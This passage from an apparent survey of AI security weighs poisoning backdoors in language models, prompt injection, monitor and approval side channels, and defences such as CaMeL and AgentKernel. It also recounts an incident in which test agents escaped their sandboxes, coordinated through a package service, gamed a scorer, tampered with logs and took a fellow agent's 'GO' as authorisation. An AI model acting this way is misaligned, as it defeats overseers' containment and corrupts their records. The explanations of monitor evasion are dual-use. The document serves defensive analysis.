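Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, calls this assumption unrealistic because it implies volumes of poisoned text that would probably never exist. *Back to the Drawing Board* makes the same complaint about compromised participants, but here the unrealistic assumption had made attacks on large models look harder than they were.

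The number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data in two further sets of experiments. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In the other, they poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests, so that it would comply with them when the trigger appeared.

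Anthropic describes the backdoors in the large experiments as simple and low-stakes, and most criminals would have little use for a model that writes gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant a more complicated backdoor or to affect a model much larger than 13 billion parameters. When Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a company may filter out strange or repetitive pages.

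Getting 250 pages onto the web is easy by comparison. Khodayari and colleagues found one site with the same instruction on 548 pages and another with a single template on 540. Those pages were not designed to plant a backdoor, and a company that removes near-copies from its training data might keep only a few of them. But they show that an ordinary site owner can publish enough text without breaking into anything.

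Robust aggregation doesn't address this route. Suppose a company trains a model on 100 of its own machines, and all of them work correctly. Then $f$ is zero, and Krum's conditions on the number of compromised participants are easily satisfied. But the machines compute correct updates from poisoned documents, so the model still learns the backdoor. The 250-document result means that a company can't dismiss poisoning just because the attacker's share of the training data is tiny. It doesn't refute *Back to the Drawing Board*, since Souly and colleagues did not test federated learning.

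### What keeps an attack rare

A search that finds no examples of an attack is informative only if it would have recognised one. Suppose the attack is present on a fraction $r$ of pages, and a search of $N$ pages recognises each example with probability $d$. The chance of finding none is about $e^{-rdN}$, so a search that comes back empty supports, with 95% confidence, the limit

$$r \le \frac{3}{dN}$$

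If a search of 1.2 billion pages recognises every example, the attack is on at most 2.5 pages in a billion. If it recognises only one skilled attack in a hundred, the limit rises to 250 in a billion, or 300 of the pages searched. The search recognises no attacks sent by email, so it sets no limit on how common they are.

Even a reliable count of attacks describes only the present, so why an attack is rare also matters. An attack on a service with a million phones is rare because the attacker would have to take over a great many of them. That obstacle doesn't weaken when attackers become more interested, and the operator can maintain it, so the attack's rarity is good evidence that the threat can be ignored. That would no longer be true if the operator let anyone register thousands of simulated phones.

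Skilled prompt injection on the web faces no such obstacle, since anybody can publish a page. Google says it has been rare because attackers considered the technique exotic and difficult, and because AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably even when an injection worked. Google expects both to change as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their work. An assistant that can pay invoices, for example, might let a thief steal €500, while one that can only summarise pages offers little to gain. The current lack of skilled attacks therefore more likely means that they are delayed than that the threat is irrelevant.

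Poisoned training data is harder to classify. Attackers can easily get pages into training sets, so lack of access can't explain why known cases are rare. They may be rare because the backdoors researchers have tested so far have little value to attackers, and that reason would disappear if someone demonstrated a more profitable one. Poisoning may also be more common than anyone knows, because a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears.

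The lack of known cases is least informative about the threat of an inference server leaking model weights over 200 days, because the intruders capable of such a theft are the hardest to notice. A company has to judge that threat by the value of the weights and the obstacles an intruder would face.

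## Whether the trusted parts hold

An engineer who assumes that the language model is lost has to rely on everything that confines it, including the monitor, its policy, the barriers between machines and the people who approve requests. If one of these fails, the risk bound no longer applies. Suppose that $n$ parts must all hold, and that part $i$ fails in a given year with probability $p_i$. The chance that at least one fails is at most

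$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

If a system relies on seven trusted parts and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 7%. The mail assistant's payment tool caps losses at €2,000, but if the cap fails, a thief could empty the account. An analyst who assumes the model is fully compromised doesn't have to guess how often attackers will fool it, but still has to judge how often the trusted parts will fail.

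### Correct proofs and insecure systems

A monitor can enforce its policy perfectly and still allow an attack if the policy is wrong. Suppose the payment tool pays only saved recipients, but the assistant can also save new ones. An attacker who controls the model can save their own account as a recipient, and the monitor will then correctly approve a payment to it. Claude Code's permission to run `ping` without asking was a similar policy mistake.

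Data can also leave by a path the monitor doesn't cover. In the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, that path ran through a site Microsoft had approved, so an analyst has to check what each permitted destination can itself do.

Human approval fails if it covers too much. In an example from Dongol, an agent holds private data, and its user, Alice, approves sending a reply. If her approval covers the next message whatever it contains, an injected instruction can use it first to send the private data to the attacker. The monitor then blocks Alice's own reply because her approval has been used up.

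Having Alice approve the exact text prevents this if she reads it, but it leaves a side channel, an unintended signal such as timing. Suppose she approves the reply "12 May", her private notes contain a product's launch date, and an injected instruction tells the agent to send that date. If the launch is on any other day, the monitor blocks the injected message, and the approved reply goes out at its planned time. If the launch is also on 12 May, the injected message matches the approved text, so the monitor lets it through one step early. An attacker who can time the agent's steps therefore learns whether the launch is on 12 May, even though the text is the same in both cases.

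### Seven assumptions behind the relative-security proofs

Dongol's proofs, including the theorem about fencing an agent's tools, apply only if the software that runs the agent meets seven assumptions. Most of the failures in the table come from the paper, and the last column lists what an operator could do about each.

| Assumption | What would break it | Whether an operator can check it |
|---|---|---|
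| Trusted execution: ordinary software runs the plan | The model can skip or change a step | Yes, from the design |
| Complete mediation: every tool call and every read of untrusted text passes through the monitor, which handles requests one by one | A browser outside the monitor; parallel calls that the monitor doesn't put in order | Partly; the operator can block every route they know of |
| Mediated reads: untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows it | The program loads an email before the monitor decides | Yes, from the code and logs |
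| Silent denials: an outsider can't tell that the monitor refused a request | A visible error message or log | Mostly, by triggering refusals and watching from outside |
| Limited observation: an outsider can't see the agent's internal steps or the monitor's state | A reply that loads a picture when the user opens it | Only for signals the operator thinks of |
| Fresh sessions: a new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | A memory feature that carries text over | Yes, if the operator controls all the storage |
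| Trusted channels: outsiders can't write to trusted sources | A calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations | Yes, but a change of settings can undo it |

The software that runs the AgentDojo benchmark meets the assumptions of complete mediation and mediated reads because it checks and then carries out every call itself. The full list of assumptions may be harder for commercial assistants to meet. Long-term memory like ChatGPT's, for example, is meant to carry information between sessions, and doing so violates the fresh-sessions assumption if the information came from a stranger.

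### What AgentKernel leaves to the operator

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating-system layer for agents. An agent would reach language models, tools and storage only through three adapters. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel works out which files and network addresses it may use. The computer's own operating system then enforces that list on the tool and every program it starts.

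The design has five conditions, and breaking any of them voids the guarantees that depend on it. Two concern secret keys. AgentKernel's private keys must stay inside it, and nobody may steal the signing key of the central registry, which issues agents' identities. A thief could use that key to forge an identity for any agent. An operator can check where the system stores its keys, but copying a key leaves the original in place, so the operator may not notice the theft. The operator must also trust specialists' judgment that nobody can break the underlying cryptography.

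Attackers must also be unable to alter the enforcement inside the operating system. An undiscovered flaw in the operating system could let them do so. An operator can install updates promptly but can't test for a flaw that nobody has found.

The last condition is that the agent can reach its tools only through the adapters. An agent that still has a password for the mail server, or can open files directly, can bypass them. An operator can check for this by searching for leftover passwords and trying to reach the tools directly from the agent's position. Zou and colleagues say that their entire security argument depends on this condition and that the deployer is responsible for meeting it. Elsewhere in the paper they call the boundary "non-bypassable by construction", which is true only of a deployment that already meets the condition.

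AgentKernel does guard against some policy mistakes. When one agent delegates work to another, digital signatures ensure that

$$S_{\text{child}} \subseteq S_{\text{parent}}$$

where $S$ is the set of things an agent may do. An overgenerous policy further down the chain can't add a permission that the parent lacked. A mistake in the first grant still passes to every agent below it.

AgentKernel labels each item in an agent's memory according to the passages it came from. If it instead labelled everything from a session as untrusted after the agent read one web page, it would never miss hostile text, but the agent could hardly use its memory. Labelling items separately means that an attacker who blurs the boundary between trusted and untrusted passages may get a label that is too lenient. Zou and colleagues accept this risk because the limits on tools would still apply. They have not yet formally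 proved their guarantees, and the enforcement uses a Linux feature with limited support on macOS and Windows.

### Measuring an honest server

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor to detect hidden data in a server's replies by comparing them with a trusted re-run. Its limit on false alarms holds only while honest replies differ from the re-run no more often than the company measured during calibration.

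Suppose 10% of honest replies contained a certain kind of mismatch during calibration, and a software update raises this to 20%. With a well-chosen bet, each reply with a mismatch doubles the monitor's score, and each reply without one multiplies it by 8/9. Over ten typical replies, the score changes by a factor of

$$2^2 \times \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^8 \approx 1.56$$

so an honest server would pass the alarm threshold of 200 after about 120 replies.

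Prompts can have the same effect. The guarantee is an average over prompts like those in the calibration sample, so it doesn't hold if someone selects prompts that make honest mismatches more common. An accomplice might do this to get the security team to stop taking the alarm seriously. The company can compare software versions, watch for changes in what customers ask, and recalibrate after each change.

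It is much harder to check that the server was uncompromised during calibration. If an intruder was already hiding data, the company would record the resulting mismatches as normal, and the same theft might never raise an alarm. The company couldn't detect this from the recorded rates. Calibrating a freshly installed server before it handles any customer requests would reduce the risk. But the company needs another trusted period after every update, and an intruder could be present during any of these periods.

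### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No outside attacker directed them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it depended heavily on containment.

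OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open access to the internet. The agents could use a shared service that downloaded software packages from the internet and supplied them to the sandboxes. The agents used this service to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. The company says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

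*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

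That effort was pointless. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the answer they needed but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Task difficulty also contributed. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

People had several chances to stop this. By 26 May, agents in earlier training runs had reached the internet through the same service, and an internal team saw some of this activity around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It took the service offline,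 fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI noticed the attack on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Containment came 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access. An analyst who calculated a maximum loss by assuming that staff would stop a run at the first alert would have underestimated how long the run continued by more than three weeks.

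The outside investigators can confirm only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings and the later takeover of the research cluster therefore comes from OpenAI.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names three principles that failed. Complete mediation failed because the package service could send requests to the internet on the agents' behalf. Secure information flow failed because the service's shared storage let supposedly isolated runs exchange messages. Least privilege failed because access that agents needed only for fetching packages gave them much wider use of the internet. OpenAI's account suggests two more failures from the paper's list of principles. The agents took control of a service that was part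 of the containment, so that service was not tamper-resistant. The decision to let the June run continue was a human weak link.

Some trusted parts held. The agents tried to manipulate the record of their actions, but OpenAI says the attempts never changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. One agent took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, but Modal confirmed that its own isolation was intact.

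The agents also fell short of full compromise, because some refused to take part, which an attacker who chose every action would not have done. One called the activity "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to attack an outside company, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation. To prevent this, approvals must arrive through a channel that no agent can write to.

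### Two readings of the incident

One reading is that containment can't hold capable models because they will find a weakness in whatever confines them. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and they found a new route within a day of OpenAI's repairs. Two agents also gained full control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. Better control of the package service would not have prevented this, because the isolation itself failed.

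*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers the other reading, that this containment lacked complete mediation and so its failure is little evidence about containment done properly. The technical report gives some support for this. When an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out only through the package service. An engineer who assumed that service was fully compromised, and listed what an attacker could reach from it, would have had to include the whole internet.

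The incident is strong evidence against treating a large, general-purpose service as trusted when hundreds of capable agents can search it for flaws. The paper concedes that containment that depends on such services is difficult to build and validate. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to test completely would have excluded the package service. The incident didn't test a small monitor that covered every path, so it doesn't settle whether trusted parts can hold.

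OpenAI's conclusions draw on both sides. It now advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust, and recommends several independent controls for each security goal. It removed the package service from the research environment and is building network controls meant to prevent one compromised service from opening a path to the internet by itself. Because ordinary changes to a system can undo a guarantee without anyone noticing, it also recommends using AI agents to attack the defences continuously. These tests can reveal that an assumption has failed, but a month without failures doesn't prove that every assumption holds.

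A full-compromise analysis can't rely on some of the other remedies. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may overstate the system's performance, because the company improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. The method worked on these agents because they wrote openly about what they were doing. An attacker who controlled everything a model writes could make the reasoning look innocent, so such monitoring can reduce risk but can't support a bound.

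### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Proofs usually assume that the hardware can be trusted. Confidential computing makes this assumption explicit, since customers trust the processor so that they don't have to trust the operating system. Chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia create a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine can't read. A company could use one to run a valuable model on a rented server. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes assurances that the data stays safe even if an attacker completely compromises the core of the operating system.

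In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protections from all three companies. It requires physical access to the server but is cheap and fairly simple. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail side-channel attack* (2025) reports that the attack can recover private signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. This worked even though the researchers' test machine had one of AMD's newer protections switched on and OpenSSL's code was designed to resist timing attacks.

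Two other attacks from that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail works on the newer type, and the researchers say it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about what is running and how the machine protects it. A customer who can't visit the data centre relies on it to know that the protection is real.

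The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix. The researchers suggest software countermeasures, which they expect to have high overhead. The Hacker News notes that there is no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

The vendors have a good answer by the standard that Carlini and colleagues set for defence claims, because they had already excluded physical access from their threat models. The complaint Wombatech reports is about exaggerated promises and misconceptions, some spread by companies that build on the chips. A buyer who hears that data is safe on a fully compromised server may not realise that "compromised" covers only software attacks.

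Whether an attacker with physical access is realistic depends on who runs the data centre. A company that keeps its own servers in a guarded data centre faces this attack mainly from intruders and dishonest staff, and it can limit both with locks, cameras and inspections. A customer who rents a server may have bought confidential computing because they don't trust the host, whose employees handle the machines every day. For that customer, a threat model that excludes physical access leaves out one of the main attackers. They also can't inspect the server themselves, and TEE.fail breaks the attestation they would use instead.

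## What the defences cost and whether they help against ordinary attackers

A defence against an extreme attacker may cost more than it saves, even if the trusted parts stay secure. If critics are right that such defences divert effort, they should do little against common attacks, or cost so much that a company would do better to spend the money elsewhere. Researchers have tested both predictions, though mostly on different systems.

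### Hardening models with impossible attacks

Some adversarial examples are unrealistic because no attacker could produce them. For instance, a program that alters the numbers describing network traffic may leave the total number of bytes inconsistent with the number of connections and the bytes in each. Engineers can still train a model on such examples to make it harder to fool, which is called hardening. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) examines whether this also protects against attacks that someone could carry out. The paper's realistic attacks took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long to generate an example as the unrealistic ones, so hardening with unrealistic examples would save a lot of computation if it worked.

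They used small classifiers in three domains. For text, the low-compute attack misspells words, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", while the realistic attack, TextFooler, substitutes synonyms ("faintly executed comedy"). For traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the low-compute attack uses the model's gradients and can break the rules of network traffic, while the realistic attack, FENCE, stays within them. For malware, the low-compute attacks change the numbers that describe a Windows program, while the realistic attack, AIMED, changes the program file and runs it in a sandbox to check that it still works.

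In each domain, Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened one copy of the model with unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, and another with the same number of realistic ones. They then ran realistic attacks on both copies. The table gives the share of attacks that each copy classified correctly.

| Data | Realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened with cheap examples | Hardened with realistic examples |
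|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News articles | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, training on unrealistic examples gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement that realistic ones did. Against a second synonym attack, it gave between a third and just over half. Most TextFooler attacks still succeeded even after training on realistic examples. For botnets, the unrealistic examples protected as well as the realistic ones and did less harm to ordinary performance. The 100% figures cover only botnet traffic, though, so they don't show how often the hardened detectors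 flagged innocent traffic. For malware, training with the gradient attack in the table added about half a percentage point, and training with two other unrealistic attacks made the model slightly worse.

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for the reason in how each attack moved an example through the model's input space. Protection carried over when both attacks moved examples in a similar direction, by a similar distance, and changed the same features. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the similarity between the unrealistic and realistic attacks was about 0.9 for text, 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, both attacks changed the number of bytes sent through one port more than any other feature. For text, the misspellings moved examples in a similar direction to the synonyms but covered a smaller region, which fits the partial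 protection. For malware, AIMED moved its examples about 2,000 times as far as the unrealistic attacks did.

"Similar distance" is a loose condition, because on two of the botnet datasets FENCE moved examples about four times as far as the low-compute attack did. Dyrmishi and colleagues also worked out the conditions after seeing the results, and three domains are too few to confirm them. Their practical advice is better supported. Generating four times as many low-compute examples gave no further protection for text or malware, so a company can try a small batch and stop if it doesn't help.

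The malware result supports the critics, because engineers who prepared for impossible attacks would have gained almost no protection against a possible one. The botnet result counts against the critics. Neither result carries over directly to containment, because hardening relies on a model generalising from its training examples, while a containment measure such as a cap on payments limits what ordinary thieves can take without relying on generalisation.

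### A simpler intrusion detector

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that a company can get more protection by choosing a simpler model than by hardening a model. elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that detect intruders in network traffic. They varied the number of layers, the number of input features and the function each artificial neuron applies, and ran gradient-based attacks on every configuration.

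The best design had one hidden layer, about 30 of the 123 available features, and the common ReLU activation function. Under the largest changes tested, attacks succeeded against this model less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for deeper ReLU networks that had been hardened by training on attacks. The small model was nearly perfect on ordinary traffic and trained in about 8 seconds, while the deepest network took over 30 seconds even without this hardening. The draft concludes that most defences against gradient attacks in this field have high overhead and little benefit.

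The comparison doesn't isolate the value of hardening, because the small model also differed from the hardened ones in depth and number of features. A hardened small model might have done better still. All the results come from one dataset. The draft attributes part of ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, which leaves the attack program little gradient to follow. An attacker who searches by trial and error doesn't need a gradient, so some of the measured robustness may disappear against the simple attacks that are most practical according to the draft.

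Cutting the number of features still resembles containment, because it leaves the attacker fewer things to change. But with only 12 features, some models were easier to attack than with 30, and they were worse at detecting ordinary intrusions.

### Gmail's file-type check

A white-box attack on Gmail led to a repair with little overhead. Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the wrong scanner examines it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases while keeping the file usable. The researchers also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, after removing its file extension so that simpler checks would not catch it.

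White-box access was realistic here because Google had open-sourced Magika and Gmail ran the same parameters, so anyone could have computed the gradients.

The researchers first trained Magika to resist small changes to files. Its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when trained for 10-byte changes and to below 90% when trained for 15-byte changes, which is unacceptable for a service that scans billions of emails. They then had Gmail scramble each file's bytes with a secret key before passing them to a privately trained version of the model. Scrambling with a single round of AES, a standard cipher, adds less than a microsecond per file and has little effect on accuracy, but further rounds reduce accuracy sharply.

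After the repair, an attacker who trained 512 imitation models and changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. This attacker had neither the production model's parameters nor the key, while the earlier figure is for an attacker who had the parameters. Someone who obtained both could still succeed, and so might someone who changed enough bytes at random. The number of bytes changed is also a poor measure of effort, since malware authors can often alter as many as they like.

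This case counts against the diversion claim, because analysing a strong attacker exposed a weakness that outsiders could reach, and Google fixed it at almost no running cost. But the fix protects only the step that chooses a scanner, so it doesn't help when the right scanner fails to recognise malware.

### Tasks that a contained agent cannot finish

The main drawback of containment for agents is that they complete fewer tasks. CaMeL makes its model write a plan before it reads anything untrusted, and some tasks can't be planned that way. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss on the AgentDojo benchmark comparatively modest, but they measured a larger one on AssetOpsBench, where several agents share industrial maintenance tasks. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success there by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest,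 GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Most failures happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent could add the step, but CaMeL could follow only the branches already in its plan. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or similar dates instead. The requesting agent then continued with its plan without detecting the substitution.

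The benefit also depends on the model. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against each model in each setting.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Attacks successful without CaMeL | Attacks successful with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
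| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The clearest evidence against the diversion claim is that a design intended for the worst case stopped nearly all the ordinary attacks in the benchmark for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The critics' best evidence is the result for GPT-5.5, where the same design stopped no attacks that the model wasn't already resisting. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attacks adapted to the model may be stronger than the benchmark's. The low figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may have a different cause, since the model finishes only 28% of its user's tasks and may often fail at the attacker's too.

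### Time and computation

CaMeL also makes agents slower and more expensive, by amounts that vary with the test. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, reports a total of 93,700 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without a defence. *ToolFence* (2026) ran a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max and measured an average of 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 without. It attributes the delay to repeated model calls as CaMeL writes and revises its code. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports delays one to two orders of magnitude longer than for an undefended agent.

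*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025), a broader comparison, reached a different conclusion about tokens. It found that defences built into a system's design add substantial delay but few tokens, and that some even save tokens by keeping irrelevant text away from the model. That conclusion is about a whole family of designs and may not hold for CaMeL. Measuring during attacks can also make a defence's added token use look smaller than it is, because an undefended agent may use extra tokens carrying out the attacker's tasks, as AttriGuard reports for its Gemini agent.

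The overhead is higher for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), CaMeL raised input on 17 tasks from 1.8 million to 3.0 million tokens, and output from 13,000 to 456,000. The paid models cost $5.40 for the whole set. Adding a check against fake page elements, such as spoofed advertising banners, raised the cost to $11.57. These sums are small compared with the value of most office work, so for many users the extra minute of waiting will matter more than the cost.

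Several 2026 designs reduce some of this overhead. CapLite doesn't rely on a model to write its security rules. It used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. None of the attacks on CapLite succeeded, while 20 of 13,935 succeeded against CaMeL. Three other defences had task completion rates under attack 5.9 to 11.6 percentage points higher than CapLite's, but let through 214 to 676 attacks.

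*ToolFence* cut the average time to 10.3 seconds. It approves a tool call without consulting a model if the call matches a blueprint, and sends only the remaining calls to a separate review. This faster design may weaken the guarantee, because decisions that rely on a model's review depend on how the model behaves.

Giving CaMeL agents separate channels for instructions and untrusted data lowered their performance by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. If stronger models keep writing better plans, much of the performance loss could disappear without any change to the design.

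### Approval requests

A product could ask the user to approve an action that its policy would otherwise block. The number of blocked tasks therefore gives a rough idea of how often CaMeL would interrupt people. Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL with their extension, CaMeLoT, on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5.

CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks, and in another 22 the plan was allowed but didn't do what the user wanted. The comparison didn't include an undefended agent, so some of those 22 tasks might have failed even without a defence.

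Both systems blocked 6 of the 16 banking tasks and 6 of the 21 tasks in the messaging service Slack, but only 5 of the 40 office tasks and none of the 20 travel tasks. Someone who gave the agent 20 tasks a day in the same mixture would face at least three or four approval requests. A person who approves that many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

CaMeLoT can check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies before a plan runs, which avoids paying to run a plan that a policy would later stop. For the comparison, Nikolaou and colleagues turned off the repair of rejected plans, except to replace code that CaMeLoT couldn't handle, so their results don't show how many of the 17 tasks would have succeeded with repair.

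### Re-running replies to detect leaks

The scheme for detecting stolen weights re-runs logged replies to check them. Each re-run takes roughly the same arithmetic per token as the original run, so checking every reply would about double the computation. Checking one in 10,000 would add about 0.01%.

At that rate, staff time would matter more than computing. Sampling would reduce the estimated 10 million false alarms a day for ChatGPT to about 1,000. The monitor that combines evidence across replies avoids most of these, but it has to be recalibrated after each update. The company also has to keep the trusted server running and guard another copy of the weights, even if it checks few replies.

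The kind of re-run used to detect weights leaking through replies can also reveal that a server is running the wrong model or has been set up incorrectly. These problems are much more common than an intruder who leaks weights for 200 days, which most companies will never face.

### Adoption

Public documents contain little evidence that widely used agents have adopted designs like CaMeL. Google DeepMind released CaMeL's code as a research project, and Nikolaou and colleagues extended it. OpenAI describes a narrower control for ChatGPT, the Safe Url check on outgoing data. Meta's Rule of Two is advice to developers and doesn't show what Meta's own products do. Companies don't have to publish how their agents work, so some may use stricter designs than they describe.

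Google is confirmed to have repaired Gmail, and the repair was also the cheapest defence to run. This fits the view that companies accept defences more readily when customers don't notice them.

### Costs paid once and costs paid on every task

A company pays for some parts of a defence when it builds or changes the system, and for others every time somebody uses it.

| Defence | Paid when building or changing the system | Paid in use |
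|---|---|---|
| Payment cap | Writing the rule | Almost nothing, until a genuine payment exceeds the cap |
| CaMeL | Writing policies; describing what each tool returns | Delay, tokens, unfinished tasks and approval requests |
| Hardening a classifier | Generating attacks and training on them | Often lower accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Gmail's scrambling | Choosing a key and training a private model | Less than a microsecond per file |
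| Leak detection | Trusted server; calibration after each update | One pass per sampled reply; investigating alarms |

CaMeL needs the tool descriptions because its model has to write code that handles a result before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider writing them a modest, one-time job. An agent whose users keep connecting new tools would need a new description for each one.

The costs in use determine which tasks justify such a design. Suppose a company values each finished task at €1, and one task in 1,000 meets an injection. (Both figures are invented.) If CaMeL prevents a fraction $u$ of tasks from being finished and lowers the attack success rate by $s$, it pays for itself when the average successful attack costs more than

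$$\frac{u \times €1}{0.001 \times s}$$

The threshold is about €600 with the average loss of 21.6 points and GPT-4.1's drop of 35.6 points in attack success. It is about €8,900 for Claude Fable 5, with a loss of 13.4 points and a drop of 1.5 points. These figures are meaningful only as rough sizes, because the calculation combines results from two benchmarks and ignores delay.

The mail assistant's payment tool already limits a theft to €2,000. On these figures, adding CaMeL to prevent such thefts could be worthwhile with GPT-4.1 but not with Claude Fable 5, and the critics would be right that the effort belongs elsewhere in the second case. If somebody found an attack that worked on Claude Fable 5 half the time, and CaMeL still stopped it, the threshold would fall to about €270 and adding CaMeL could be worthwhile with that model too. The company could also use CaMeL only for tasks in which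 the assistant reads strangers' mail and can make payments, so that other tasks, such as summarising the news, avoid the delay.
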